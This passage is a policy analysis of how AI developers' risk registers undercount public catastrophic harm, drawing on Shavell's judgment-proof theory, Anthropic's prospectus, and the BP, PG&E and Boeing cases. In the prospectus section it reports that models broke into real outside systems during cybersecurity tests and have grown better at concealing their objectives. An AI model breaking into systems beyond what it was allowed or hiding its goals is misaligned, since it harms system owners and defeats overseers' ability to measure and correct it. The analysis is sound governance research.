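Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident. That person will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, since either would take everything. Shavell then considers an electric utility with assets of $100 million that could build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build a plant that it shouldn't build, and if it does build, it may spend too little on safety. An AI developer faces the same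 two decisions when it chooses whether to train or release a dangerous model and how many safeguards to add, though the $1 billion safeguard illustrates only the decision about safeguards.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, states the problem in a form very close to the formula above. Let x be the amount someone spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, h the harm, and y the person's assets. Society does best when the person minimises

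x + p(x)h

but the person actually minimises

x + p(x) min(y, h).

For society, spending on care should continue until one more dollar reduces the expected harm by one dollar. A person whose assets can't cover the harm stops when one more dollar reduces their expected payment by one dollar. They stop spending sooner because their payment is less than the harm and each extra dollar buys less safety than the one before.

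How much sooner depends on how well safety spending works. Suppose, for illustration, that doubling the spending always halves the probability of catastrophe. The best amount to spend then rises with the square root of the potential loss. The $500 billion company stands to lose only a twentieth of the $10 trillion harm, so it would spend about 22% of what society would want, and the catastrophe would be about four and a half times as likely as it would be with the spending society would want.

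The example so far assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a company that took proper care pays nothing. If courts treated the $1 billion safeguard as proper care, buying it would remove the company's whole expected liability instead of half. The company would then need to be worth more than $1 trillion for the safeguard to be worthwhile, down from $2 trillion under strict liability, so the $500 billion company would still refuse to buy it.

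Shavell's y differs slightly from W because it stands for wealth that a court can take, whereas an AI company's market value consists largely of profits that investors expect in future. Market value is the better measure of what the owners could lose, but victims couldn't collect most of it. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed for its share sale. A catastrophe could wipe out more than a trillion dollars of market value without providing any money to compensate victims.

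#### Whether executives think this way

The theory has some support outside AI. Trout reports that studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence that companies take less care when they couldn't pay for the harm. (Cases in which companies managed public hazards as business risks are a subject of their own.)

Trout doubts that the cap is the main problem with AI developers' incentives. In 2025 Trout tested whether the leading companies could survive an unexpected liability of $20 billion, which is about the most that commercial insurers would cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, but many of the start-ups probably couldn't. Trout concluded that other forces matter more, including the race for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that rivals can copy for free. Trout suspects that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would act much differently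 if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

We can't infer much from the $20 billion test about a $10 trillion catastrophe, which is 500 times as large. Trout's own 2026 article warns that a large enough catastrophe would leave AI companies insolvent, with victims or taxpayers paying the rest. A stronger objection is that the judgment-proof model counts only a company's current assets, leaving out future profits and everything people value apart from money. Using W in place of current assets accounts for future profits but not for the other motives, which could be strong, since an AI company's executives and their families would live through the same epidemic as everyone else.

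Such motives may well make a company safer than we would predict from its expected losses. They are also a reason to record public harm openly. If the leaders already care about deaths, a register that lists only lawsuits and lost customers leaves out something that matters to them.

#### Ruin as a special kind of loss

Companies can consider more than expected loss when they rank events. Most leaders would consider losing their company much worse than a long series of small losses with the same expected cost. They could therefore set a survival limit, such as allowing no single event more than a 0.05% chance per year of ending the company.

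The example's 0.1% chance of catastrophe would exceed that limit. The supply failure wouldn't, because the company could survive a $20 billion loss. The safeguard would reduce the chance of catastrophe to exactly 0.05%, so the company would have to buy it or find something equally good. A company concerned only with its own survival would therefore make the best decision for society.

This is a good objection to the dilution argument as people usually state it, but a survival limit has weaknesses too. It treats all ruinous events alike, so an accounting fraud that bankrupted the company would count as much as an epidemic. It also gives the company no reason to reduce the chance of an epidemic below 0.05% a year, although society might want it far lower.

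The other weakness is that an AI company can also fail by falling behind its competitors. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Suppose a company's leaders believe that a long delay for extra safety tests carries a 2% chance of ruining the company, and that releasing the model without those tests carries a 0.1% chance. If their top priority is avoiding ruin, they will release the model without the tests.

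### Whether registers have to count only firm loss

Companies commonly rank the events in a risk register by how much they would lose, but no standard requires this. A company can make protecting the public one of its objectives, and Anthropic has a legal duty to weigh the public's interests.

Giving even a fairly small weight to outsiders' losses would change the decisions in the example. Suppose the $500 billion company counts its own losses in full and everyone else's at a fixed fraction. Of the $10 trillion in harm, $500 billion falls on the company and $9.5 trillion on others. If the fraction is about 5%, the catastrophe ranks equal to the supply failure, and at about 16% the safeguard is worth its cost.

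A company can avoid the worst of the dilution without being wholly selfless, but it needs to choose how much each dollar of public harm counts, or adopt a rule that serves the same purpose. A general duty to balance interests doesn't give a risk officer that number. Two reasonable officers could read the same charter and choose 1 cent and 50 cents.

Companies rarely publish their risk registers, so outsiders can't check how they score public harm. The closest public evidence is in the documents companies write for investors.

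#### Anthropic's risk factors

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026. US law requires a prospectus to describe the risks of buying the shares, and Anthropic described them at unusual length. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that they take up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts almost 70,000 words of risk factors, while Meta's filing had fewer than 16,000.

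In the best-known sentence of its SEC filing, which ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) prints in full, Anthropic reports that people inside the company, outside researchers, regulators and others have raised concerns that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". They are especially concerned about AI that someone misuses, copies, turns into a weapon or lets operate with great autonomy.

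Elsewhere Anthropic describes public dangers as business risks. If its models improve faster than its safety measures, it expects "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" to become more likely and to damage its business. It adds that a serious accident with another company's AI could also hurt it, through public backlash and new regulation. But if Anthropic itself caused a disaster, the public's losses could far exceed everything the company owns.

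Mowshowitz objects that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it makes Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. The criticism of the wording is fair, but Anthropic did disclose the underlying problems. Mills reports that the company told investors four of its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warned it may become less able to measure whether its models are aligned with human intentions, because the models have become better at concealing their objectives.

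The business language is also to be expected in a prospectus, which is meant to inform investors about how they might lose money. It shows how a company describes a societal risk when it is required to discuss its own potential losses. It is weak evidence of how Anthropic ranks risks internally, where it uses other measures in its Risk Reports.

Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. That estimate covers AI from every developer, and it isn't a yearly figure. But even a 1% chance of extinction through Anthropic's own models would mean an expected loss of $15 billion to its owners, enough to put the risk near the top of almost any register. A catastrophe that leaders consider likely would therefore still show up despite the cap on owners' losses, but the cap makes human extinction count as the same loss to them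 as an ordinary bankruptcy.

#### Annual reports

For *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to classify every passage about AI in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK. The reports covered 2020 to 2025 and part of 2026. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but only 4.3% of all reports in 2025 had what they call substantive disclosure of AI risk.

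To count as substantive, a passage must describe a specific mechanism and give concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets, such as a company saying it has set aside £5 million to bring three AI systems into line with European law by a certain date. A company that writes only that AI regulation may affect its compliance obligations gets a "moderate" rating. Almost four-fifths of the reports that mentioned AI risk were in that middle group, so companies typically named a problem without explaining how it might arise or what they were doing about it.

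The 4.3% figure probably makes companies look a little vaguer than they are. Each report got the rating that most of its passages received, so a report with one detailed passage and three vague ones didn't count as substantive. In a check against 474 passages that a person had labelled, the classifier found 97% of the real mentions of AI risk, and 82% of the passages it flagged did mention AI risk. It was much less reliable at sorting risks into types.

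With that caution, the most common risk types in 2025 were competition, cybersecurity, and operational or technical problems, each appearing in about a quarter of all reports. National security appeared in 2.7%. None of the ten categories was for mass harm to the public. When the researchers let the model label 96 risk passages freely, it produced no themes outside those categories.

A similar American study, *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025), found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk in their annual filings rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Companies most often mentioned legal and competitive risks, and many gave few details of what they were doing about them.

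These results fit the premise that companies describe AI risk mainly as risk to themselves, but they don't prove it. The UK companies include banks, investment funds, retailers and energy firms, but not developers of the most advanced AI. A supermarket, for example, has little reason to write about engineered epidemics. An annual report is also not a risk register, and Jaworski and Sutton stress that a company may know far more than it discloses and may keep its language vague because details could expose it to lawsuits or alarm investors.

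### Severity bands, opportunities and insurance

A company can understate a societal risk even if the company is worth more than the harm. The top band of the five-point scale described earlier starts at $500 million, so the scale effectively caps losses at that amount rather than at the company's whole value.

Adding higher severity bands helps only if the scale measures harm to the public. If it measures the company's own losses, a company worth $500 billion would never use a band above $500 billion, because it can't lose more than it is worth.

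Even a company that extends its severity scale and scores every public harm honestly can rank those harms in the wrong order, because many companies multiply severity scores by likelihood scores. Suppose each step of severity means ten times the harm, from 1 for $1 million to 8 for $10 trillion, and each step of likelihood means ten times the chance, from 1 for 0.1% to 3 for 10%. The catastrophe, with a 0.1% chance of $10 trillion in harm, gets an 8 for severity and a 1 for likelihood. A supply failure with a 10% chance of costing $10 billion gets a 5 and a 3. Multiplying the scores gives the supply failure 15 and the catastrophe 8. But when each step multiplies the quantity by ten, the scores should be added. The catastrophe then gets 9 and the supply failure 8, which is the same order as their expected harms of $10 billion and $1 billion.

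#### Setting gains against losses

ISO 31000 defines risk to include good effects as well as bad ones, so a company may subtract a risk from the opportunity that comes with it. Suppose the $500 billion company expects to earn an extra $2 billion by releasing its model without further tests, and the release carries the 0.1% chance of catastrophe. The company subtracts its own expected loss of $0.5 billion and records a net gain of $1.5 billion.

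The company's mistake is to count its own gains in full but only a twentieth of the possible harm. Counting benefits is reasonable in itself, since a new model may help cure diseases or make people richer. But if the company counted all the harm, the release would be worthwhile only if it also brought other people at least $8 billion in benefits.

A company's risk register can even list a safety measure as a risk. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that delaying, restricting or cancelling a release for safety reasons could hurt its competitive position and customer relations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Investors need that information, but a company that ranks every risk by loss to the firm might rank a safety delay above the accident it is meant to prevent, because the delay is much more likely.

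#### Disclaimers and insurance as treatment

A company can also lower its expected loss by shifting losses to others. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) notes that providers of automated legal services often limit their liability in their contracts with users. If such a provider gives thousands of people the same bad advice, the liability limit reduces what it owes them but doesn't help those who lost their cases. A risk register based on the company's losses would still show this as successful treatment of the risk. Liability limits are less useful to a company whose model helps to start an epidemic, because most of the victims would have no contract with it.

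Insurance against medium-sized harms likewise lowers the firm loss and leaves the public harm as it was. The victims are more likely to receive their money, which is a real benefit, but the harm is no less likely unless the insurer also demands better safeguards. (Some scholars want to make insurance compulsory for that reason.)

Insurance can't protect a company's owners from the largest catastrophes. If a $500 billion company had $20 billion of cover and faced $10 trillion in claims, the insurers' money would go to the victims and the owners would still lose their whole investment. Shavell showed that people have less reason to buy insurance when their potential liability exceeds their assets. A person with $30,000 who bought full cover for a $100,000 liability would spend 70% of the premium on losses he would never have had to pay.

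Little of this insurance is for sale. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for any single insurer, and perhaps for the whole industry. US state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Trout expects the largest AI companies to respond by insuring themselves through subsidiaries, as Google and Microsoft already do for other risks. The unit that builds the models could then mark a risk as "transferred" in its register, although the cost would fall on another part of the same company.

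## When public hazards were managed as business risks

Oil companies, gas utilities and aircraft makers also do work that can kill people outside the company. After several large accidents, investigators and courts examined how these companies had handled the danger internally. Their findings are some of the best evidence on whether corporate risk management understates public harm. Because the sample leaves out companies whose risk management prevented accidents, it can show how the process fails but not how often.

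### BP's Macondo well

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas escaped from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The accident killed 11 men and caused the largest offshore oil spill in US history. The cement that BP and its contractor Halliburton had pumped to the bottom of the well had failed to seal it.

BP's drilling team was supposed to use a risk register to identify the well's hazards and their consequences. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), the register covered only how each risk might affect time and cost, and did not include safety.

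This measure was too narrow even for a company that cared only about its own losses, since a blowout could cost BP far more than a few days' delay. The cap on the firm's losses therefore doesn't explain the omission. The team was tracking one project's budget and schedule, and a risk register kept for that purpose can leave out a disaster that would matter enormously to the whole company. An AI company could make the same mistake if the team building a model recorded only risks that might delay the launch.

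Adding a safety column to the register probably wouldn't have prevented the blowout, because the investigators found no sign that the team used the register once drilling began. BP required specialists from outside the team to review a well's plan before drilling, but it required no such review during drilling, when the team leader largely decided whether to analyse a risk formally. Almost every decision the investigators thought might have contributed to the blowout came in this later stage. BP's procedure for reviewing changes applied only to departures from the approved well plan. It didn't cover the steps for temporarily sealing the well, which the team revised several times in the nine days before the blowout.

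A joint inquiry by the US Coast Guard and the offshore drilling regulator similarly found no evidence that BP had formally assessed the risk of critical decisions in the days before the blowout (Business Insurance, 2011).

The team did track time and money closely. The rig cost about $533,000 a day, and the well was at least 38 days late and had cost more than $142 million, against a planned $96 million. Halliburton's engineer recommended getting more centralizers, which hold the steel pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can surround it evenly. A BP manager objected that they might get stuck and that installing them would take ten hours, which comes to about $220,000 at the rig's daily rate.

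The National Commission's investigators listed nine decisions that increased the risk. Each had a safer alternative, and seven of the nine decisions saved time. Almost all of BP's staff denied that cost pressure had affected them, but the investigators inferred that it had, perhaps unconsciously. The inference is reasonable, although they picked out these decisions knowing the outcome, and drilling crews make many time-saving choices that do no harm.

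BP put safety first in its staff appraisals but measured it by counting injuries and safety meetings, and a crew can have an excellent injury record until the day of a blowout. In 2008, an internal BP review warned that engineers and operating staff didn't fully understand the major hazards, and that the results of risk assessments were "not integrated". BP introduced stronger procedures in 2010, but this was too late for the Macondo well.

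BP's register used the wrong measure and had little connection to the decisions that mattered. The case is weak evidence against managing public and business risks together, because BP never put safety into this register.

### PG&E's pipeline in San Bruno

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, included public safety in its enterprise risk management (ERM). On September 9, 2010, one of its gas pipelines ruptured under a residential street in the city of San Bruno. The explosion killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes, according to the interim report of the Independent Review Panel (2011), a group of experts formed by the state's utility regulator to investigate.

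According to the Independent Review Panel's final report, PG&E's senior executives chose the company's ten worst catastrophic risks mainly by how severe the consequences could be. They gave less weight to likelihood because, as the panel heard, "probabilities are so difficult to know". Each risk had an owner among the company's 18 senior vice presidents, who worked with a team to propose a response. PG&E considered consequences for public health and safety as well as for its finances and reputation. It classed a gas accident as "major" if it caused a significant injury, whatever the accident cost the company.

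In early 2007 PG&E's executives put the safety of the gas and electric systems on the list and told the board that work to reduce the danger would begin that quarter. PG&E had done well by the standards of the dilution argument, since it had identified the right hazard, counted harm to people, ranked the risk near the top and informed the directors.

Three years later, much of the work had still not been done. Van Derbeken (2011) reported in the *San Francisco Chronicle* that two months before the explosion, PG&E's own risk management group had warned top officials that gaps in records, upkeep and emergency planning created an "unacceptable risk" of disaster. The panel concluded that the company had not followed through.

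One reason was that PG&E never analysed the risk in enough detail to act on it. The panel found no estimates of how likely a particular stretch of pipe was to explode, and no comparison of the costs and benefits of different remedies. Executives treated compliance with regulations as the way to achieve safety. When the panel asked them about their safety programme, they talked about worker safety, much as BP had counted injuries.

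The budget was another reason. PG&E paid for mandatory work first and sorted the rest into three priorities. Executives could debate and defer any of this remaining work. The lowest priority would have included a project to refit pipelines so that inspection devices could pass through them. Only about 17% of PG&E's transmission system could take these devices, compared with an average of 40% at similar utilities. PG&E told the panel that it received about 98% of the money it requested for compliance work, so a lack of funding from the regulator is a poor explanation.

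PG&E also had a specialist programme for this hazard, with its own engineers, technical criteria and federal rules. In this respect it resembled an AI company with a separate safety framework. But the number of engineers assigned to the programme largely determined how many pipelines it could assess. State auditors found in 2010 that PG&E was using an "exception" process to delay critical repairs, and that staff had written some of the exception reports only after acting on the exceptions. A separate programme with its own rules didn't protect the public either, because it depended on the same executives for money and let the company grant itself exceptions.

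Of these cases, San Bruno most strongly supports the view that listing a hazard in the corporate risk register isn't enough. But the panel didn't recommend taking public safety out of ERM. It wanted PG&E to hire professional risk analysts and the board to require a rigorous analysis of each of the top ten risks.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

After two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, stockholders sued the company's directors and some of its executives on Boeing's behalf. They alleged that the board had failed to monitor airplane safety, which was critical to the business, and had wrongly focused on rapid production. In 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery concluded that the stockholders had successfully alleged a substantial likelihood of liability for most of the directors. The board then agreed to settle for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra, a legal news site.

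The court was ruling on the pleadings, so it considered only whether the stockholders would have a case if their allegations were true. The parties settled before a trial could test them. If the allegations were right, Boeing's directors paid too little attention to a hazard that should have been at the top of their agenda. That would be a failure in assigning responsibility for the hazard and reporting on it, which could happen under any system for scoring risks.

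The lawsuit also treated a public disaster as a business loss. The stockholders sought compensation for what the crashes had cost Boeing, so any money recovered would go to the company, not to the passengers' families. Such a suit can still push directors to take safety seriously, but the size of the claim depends on the company's losses.

### California's rules for scoring safety

After the San Bruno explosion, California left public safety risks in its utilities' enterprise risk registers but changed how the utilities had to score those risks and how they funded work to reduce them. The California Public Utilities Commission (2014), the state's utility regulator, created two procedures that precede a rate case, in which a utility asks permission to charge customers for its planned spending. In the first, the large utilities submit their risk-scoring methods for review. In the second, each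 utility reports its main safety risks and its plans to reduce them, and it then bases its funding request on that report. These procedures addressed a problem at PG&E, whose list of catastrophic risks hadn't determined its budget.

Four years later, the regulator's *Phase Two Decision Adopting Safety Model Assessment Proceeding (S-MAP) Settlement Agreement* (2018) approved a detailed scoring method agreed between the utilities, consumer advocates and large energy users. For each kind of consequence, such as deaths, lost service or financial damage, a utility set a range from zero to a very bad outcome and assigned a weight. It then combined an event's consequences into a single unitless score. Safety had to carry at least 40% of the weight unless the utility could justify less.

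Suppose a utility gives safety 40% of the weight, money 40% and reliability 20%. Its safety range runs from 0 to 100 deaths and its financial range from $0 to $5 billion. A gas explosion that kills 10 people and costs $500 million is a tenth of the way up both ranges, so it gets 4 points for safety and 4 for money, or 8 out of a possible 100. An equipment failure that costs $600 million and kills nobody gets 4.8. (To keep the arithmetic short, neither event interrupts supply, and points rise in proportion to harm.)

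The utility then multiplies each score by the event's likelihood. If the explosion has a 2% chance per year, its risk score is 0.16. New inspection equipment that halved this chance for $10 million a year would lower the risk score by 0.08, or 0.008 per million dollars. The utility can compare that figure with those for its other projects.

How much the 40% minimum protects safety depends on the range used for safety. If the utility extended that range to 1,000 deaths and kept the weight at 40%, the ten deaths would get 0.4 points instead of 4, and the explosion would rank below the equipment failure.

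| | Safety range of 100 deaths | Safety range of 1,000 deaths | Standard value of $15 million per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion: 10 deaths and $500 million | 8 points | 4.4 points | $650 million |
| Equipment failure: $600 million | 4.8 points | 4.8 points | $600 million |
| Value that the scale puts on one death | $50 million | $5 million | $15 million |

The last column illustrates the method that replaced the weighted score (the $15 million is an invented figure). In its *Phase II Decision Adopting Modifications to the Risk-Based Decision-Making Framework* (2022), the regulator noted that the weights had in effect set an exchange rate between safety and money. It adopted a cost-benefit approach with standard dollar values for safety and for reliable electricity and gas, starting with PG&E's 2024 filing. The regulator wanted a more transparent and accountable process, and a standard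 value prevents a utility from making deaths count for less by choosing a wider range.

The new approach has no minimum share for safety, so its results depend heavily on the dollar values used. At $15 million per death, the inspection equipment would prevent an expected $6.5 million of harm a year and cost $10 million. At the $50 million implied by the first scale, it would prevent $10 million and break even. Some people will object to putting any price on a life, but the weighted score also did this implicitly, so fewer readers of a utility's filing would have noticed.

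The California regulator's *Phase Two Decision Adopting Risk Spending Accountability Report Requirements* (2019) also requires utilities to report how their actual spending on reducing risk compares with what the regulator had approved. It introduced safety performance metrics as well. A utility that let its safety work lapse for three years, as PG&E did, would now have to explain the gap in public.

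There is little evidence on whether these rules have made anyone safer. In a background paper for a hearing ten years after San Bruno, the California State Senate (2020) said the reforms had not eliminated the dangers of gas infrastructure, and cited a 2017 explosion on another company's pipeline. That explosion happened before the 2018 scoring rules, so it is little evidence of whether they work. The utilities made their first filings under those rules between 2020 and 2022, for budgets beginning in 2023 or later. Deadly pipeline explosions are also so rare that a few years without one would be only weak evidence that the rules had improved safety.

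California therefore shows how a company can score public harm inside its ordinary risk process, but it does not yet prove that doing so prevents disasters.

### How far the lessons apply to AI

The weighted score would work badly for AI catastrophes. A company that wanted to include an epidemic would have to extend its safety range to perhaps ten million deaths. If it kept the utility's weights and its $5 billion financial range, each death would count as much as a $500 loss. The company could truthfully report that safety made up 40% of its score while treating a fatal accident as trivial. Standard dollar values for a death avoid this problem because they don't depend on the worst event on the scale.

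Both methods still need an estimate of likelihood. Utilities can base theirs on decades of records of leaks, repairs and ruptures, while AI developers have no such records for epidemics. A California regulator explained in Utility Dive that utilities have to use data instead of expert opinion when data are available.

Thin records make it hard to decide how much to spend, but they may not prevent a company from ranking its risks. Suppose experts put the chance that a company's model helps cause an epidemic with ten million deaths at between 0.001% and 1% a year. At $15 million per death, the expected harm is between $1.5 billion and $1.5 trillion a year. Even the lowest figure is above the $1 billion expected cost of the supply failure in the earlier example, so the epidemic ranks first throughout the range. But the range is too wide for the company to judge whether a safeguard that costs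 $10 billion a year is worth the money.

Anyone can move a scenario to the top of the ranking by imagining enough deaths, and without records it is difficult to show that the estimated probability is too high. A company would need another way to test which scenarios are credible, such as the threat models and evaluations that safety frameworks already use.

PG&E's experience also shows that cautious guesses can distort a ranking. When the company lacked data on a stretch of pipe, it used default values that raised the pipe's risk score. It could inspect only a limited number of pipes and started with the highest scores, so, as the Independent Review Panel pointed out, it didn't necessarily inspect the most dangerous ones first. An AI company that assumed the worst about every untested ability of its models could likewise use up its evaluators' time on the wrong hazards.

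BP and PG&E could have fixed some of these problems without better estimates of how likely an accident was. BP's team could have reviewed its last-minute changes, and PG&E's executives could have paid for work they had already told the board they would do. An AI company can apply both lessons now by requiring a review when staff change a safeguard shortly before a launch and by giving each catastrophic risk in its register a budget and a deadline.

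A regulator required California's utilities to do this. The utilities can also recover approved safety spending from customers, whereas an AI company has to pay for safeguards with money it could use to compete. A developer that voluntarily adopted California's scoring method could still change the dollar values or ignore the result when a safeguard became expensive.

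## The case for integration and the risk of an isolated safety framework

PG&E's specialist pipeline programme still depended on executives who could put off its work. People who want AI companies to manage societal catastrophic risk through ERM fear that safety frameworks will end up in the same position. Their worry is siloing, where safety work goes on apart from the budgets, incentives, information and decisions that run the company. The argument has three premises:

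- A company's decisions follow its budgets, its incentives and its board's attention.
- ERM has a claim on all of these.
- Staff can comply on paper with a framework outside ERM while the company carries on as before.

If all three hold, a company that sets excellent thresholds but ignores its safety team could be more dangerous than one with rougher thresholds that its executives have to budget for.

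### Complying on paper

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires thorough biological testing before any release. The safety team thinks two weeks of tests would have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous ability. But the company allocated its computing power months ago, research managers earn bonuses for launching on time, and the board has already seen a launch date. The team gets three days, which raises the chance of missing the ability to 50%. It still runs every test on its list, finds nothing and files its report, so the company has followed its framework despite the weaker testing.

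Executives made the decision that mattered, how to divide the computing power, in a budget meeting that the framework didn't cover. Nobody broke a rule or overruled the safety team. If the tests had been in the risk register with an owner and a cost, someone would have had to either pay for the two weeks or record that the company was accepting a higher risk.

Budgets and incentives clearly drive decisions, but it is less clear that ERM controls them. BP's drilling team apparently stopped using its risk register, and PG&E's executives left much of the work on a top-ten risk undone. Risk work can thus be isolated from decisions even within ERM. The argument for integration therefore supports connecting safety work to whatever process allocates money and computing power, which at a young AI company may not be called ERM.

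At least one company has not kept to its framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. A draft of xAI's framework had also included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published in August, omitted the capability thresholds.

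xAI's safety commitments clearly had little hold on that launch. But an ERM department would have reported to the same chief executive, so integration might have changed nothing.

### What the two processes could share

Some safeguards protect both the company and the public. The clearest example is security for a model's weights, since a thief could sell the technology to a competitor or run the model without its restrictions. Suppose better security costs $300 million a year, saves the company an expected $200 million in lost business, and spares the public an expected $200 million in harm. Risk managers whose register counts only the company's losses would reject it, and so would a safety team that counts only public harm. The benefits total $400 million, so the company should buy it, but only someone who sees both figures would know that it's worth the money.

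Developers describe their safeguards for model weights more precisely than their other safeguards. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks and gave Amazon the top mark for protecting weights, 74%. Amazon's framework has nearly three pages on security and names particular encryption standards. No company scored above 40% for its safeguards against misuse of a released model. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because security teams can borrow from established cybersecurity practice. Companies may also have a financial motive, because a stolen model costs its owner money. That motive isn't always enough, since xAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored zero for protecting weights.

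Catastrophic AI risks also involve several departments. If a test finds that a model can help make a weapon, the security team may have to restrict access to the weights, sales staff may have to delay promised features, and lawyers may have to notify a regulator. Under ERM, a central team normally coordinates this work. Nine of the twelve frameworks described no such team, and NVIDIA's scored highest on this, at 50%.

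ERM also makes top management answerable for risk. ISO 31000 gives senior executives ultimate responsibility for it, so the people who set a company's priorities have to know what could go wrong. In addition, ERM offers methods that other industries have used for decades. In fault tree analysis, for example, engineers start from a disaster and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. A developer could use this to identify which safeguards would all have to fail before a novice obtained a weapon. However, engineers have done little to test such methods on advanced AI.

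### Comparing frameworks with risk standards

Critics have faulted safety frameworks for neglecting ordinary risk management almost since the first frameworks appeared. In October 2023, a month after Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy, Simeon Campos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies, posted *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. Campos argued that the policies lacked basic components of risk management, such as a stated level of acceptable risk, and that they gave a misleadingly reassuring picture of the danger. He wanted developers to build on established risk management instead.

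The policies had prominent defenders that month. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that a promise to stop under defined conditions was more workable than a general call for a pause. Paul Christiano, who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, saw the policies as a useful step but no substitute for regulation. Neither man really answered Campos, since a policy can be more practical than a pause and still be poor risk management. Anthropic's Risk Reports now state an overall level of risk, which goes some way towards what Campos wanted.

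Two years later, *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) systematically compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with ISO 31000, Guide 51, and the standards for AI and medical devices.

The finding on resources is the most relevant to siloing. Under risk standards, a company should allocate enough money and staff across the firm to manage its risks. Most of the five frameworks were ambiguous about this or didn't address it. A framework can therefore name a responsible officer and list that officer's duties but leave open whether the officer will have the budget for any of them.

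The frameworks also rarely explained why companies set their thresholds where they did. Anthropic was among the most explicit, but it said only that it had loosely modelled its levels on the American government's safety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Aviation regulators, by comparison, allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying.

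AI companies seldom connected their thresholds to likelihood and severity. Ziosi and colleagues found it unclear whether levels in different fields correspond to comparable risks. If a model reached the fourth level for biological weapons and the third for automated AI research, a board could not safely assume that the biological risk was greater, and it would have no good basis for deciding which problem should get the next safety engineer.

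The standards had other weaknesses. The general ones don't explicitly cover reporting channels for serious incidents, and risk standards rarely include outside stress tests, while several AI frameworks have one or both. Anthropic and Microsoft also run quick early tests that trigger deeper ones. This is a sensible way to ration scarce evaluators, but general risk standards rarely mention it. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and the AI standards predate general-purpose models. Ziosi and colleagues therefore recommend combining the rigour of the standards with the special features of the frameworks.

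That supports using better methods but does not by itself justify putting catastrophic risk into the corporate register. A company could follow ISO 31000 perfectly in a standalone process with its own staff and board committee. Only the findings on resources and top management's role directly concern how safety work connects to the rest of the company.

### Scoring twelve frameworks on 65 criteria

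Stelling and colleagues, all at SaferAI at the time, made a similar comparison using scores. They derived 65 criteria from a method that Campos and others had based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

Each company received between 0% and 100% on each criterion, which made 780 scores in all. A company that wrote "we will" scored higher than one that wrote "we may consider". One researcher scored governance and another scored the rest. Two more then checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

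Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere, a developer of AI for businesses, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%. Governance scores ranged from 7% to 49%, with a median of 20%.

| Governance practice | Highest score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for deciding whether to proceed | 75%, shared by six companies | Nine of the twelve scored at least 50% |
| Board risk committee | 90%, OpenAI and Naver | Nine scored 10% or less |
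| Management risk committee | 90%, G42 | Ten scored 0% |
| Executive risk officer | 75%, Anthropic | Nine scored 0% |
| Internal audit | 50%, Microsoft | Seven scored 0% |
| Central risk team | 50%, NVIDIA | Nine scored 0% |

Most companies had reasonably clear rules for deciding whether to develop or release a model, but few described the officers, committees and auditors who would make sure the company followed them. We would expect this pattern if safety frameworks were isolated from the rest of corporate risk management.

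We would also see this if companies left their ordinary governance out of a document about AI. Microsoft and Amazon are large listed companies with established audit and risk functions, yet they scored 24% and 22% for governance. Microsoft did state that its framework is subject to the company's wider governance procedures, including independent internal audit, which is close to a linked arrangement. Amazon scored zero for internal audit because its framework doesn't mention any. Amazon has internal auditors, but an outsider can't tell from the framework whether they review AI safety.

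Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored companies' documents rather than their practices. A company with careful procedures but a short policy would score badly, and one that ignored its impressive policy would score well. They also scored whether a commitment was present without judging its quality, so a company could earn marks for a threshold so high that a dangerous model would not reach it.

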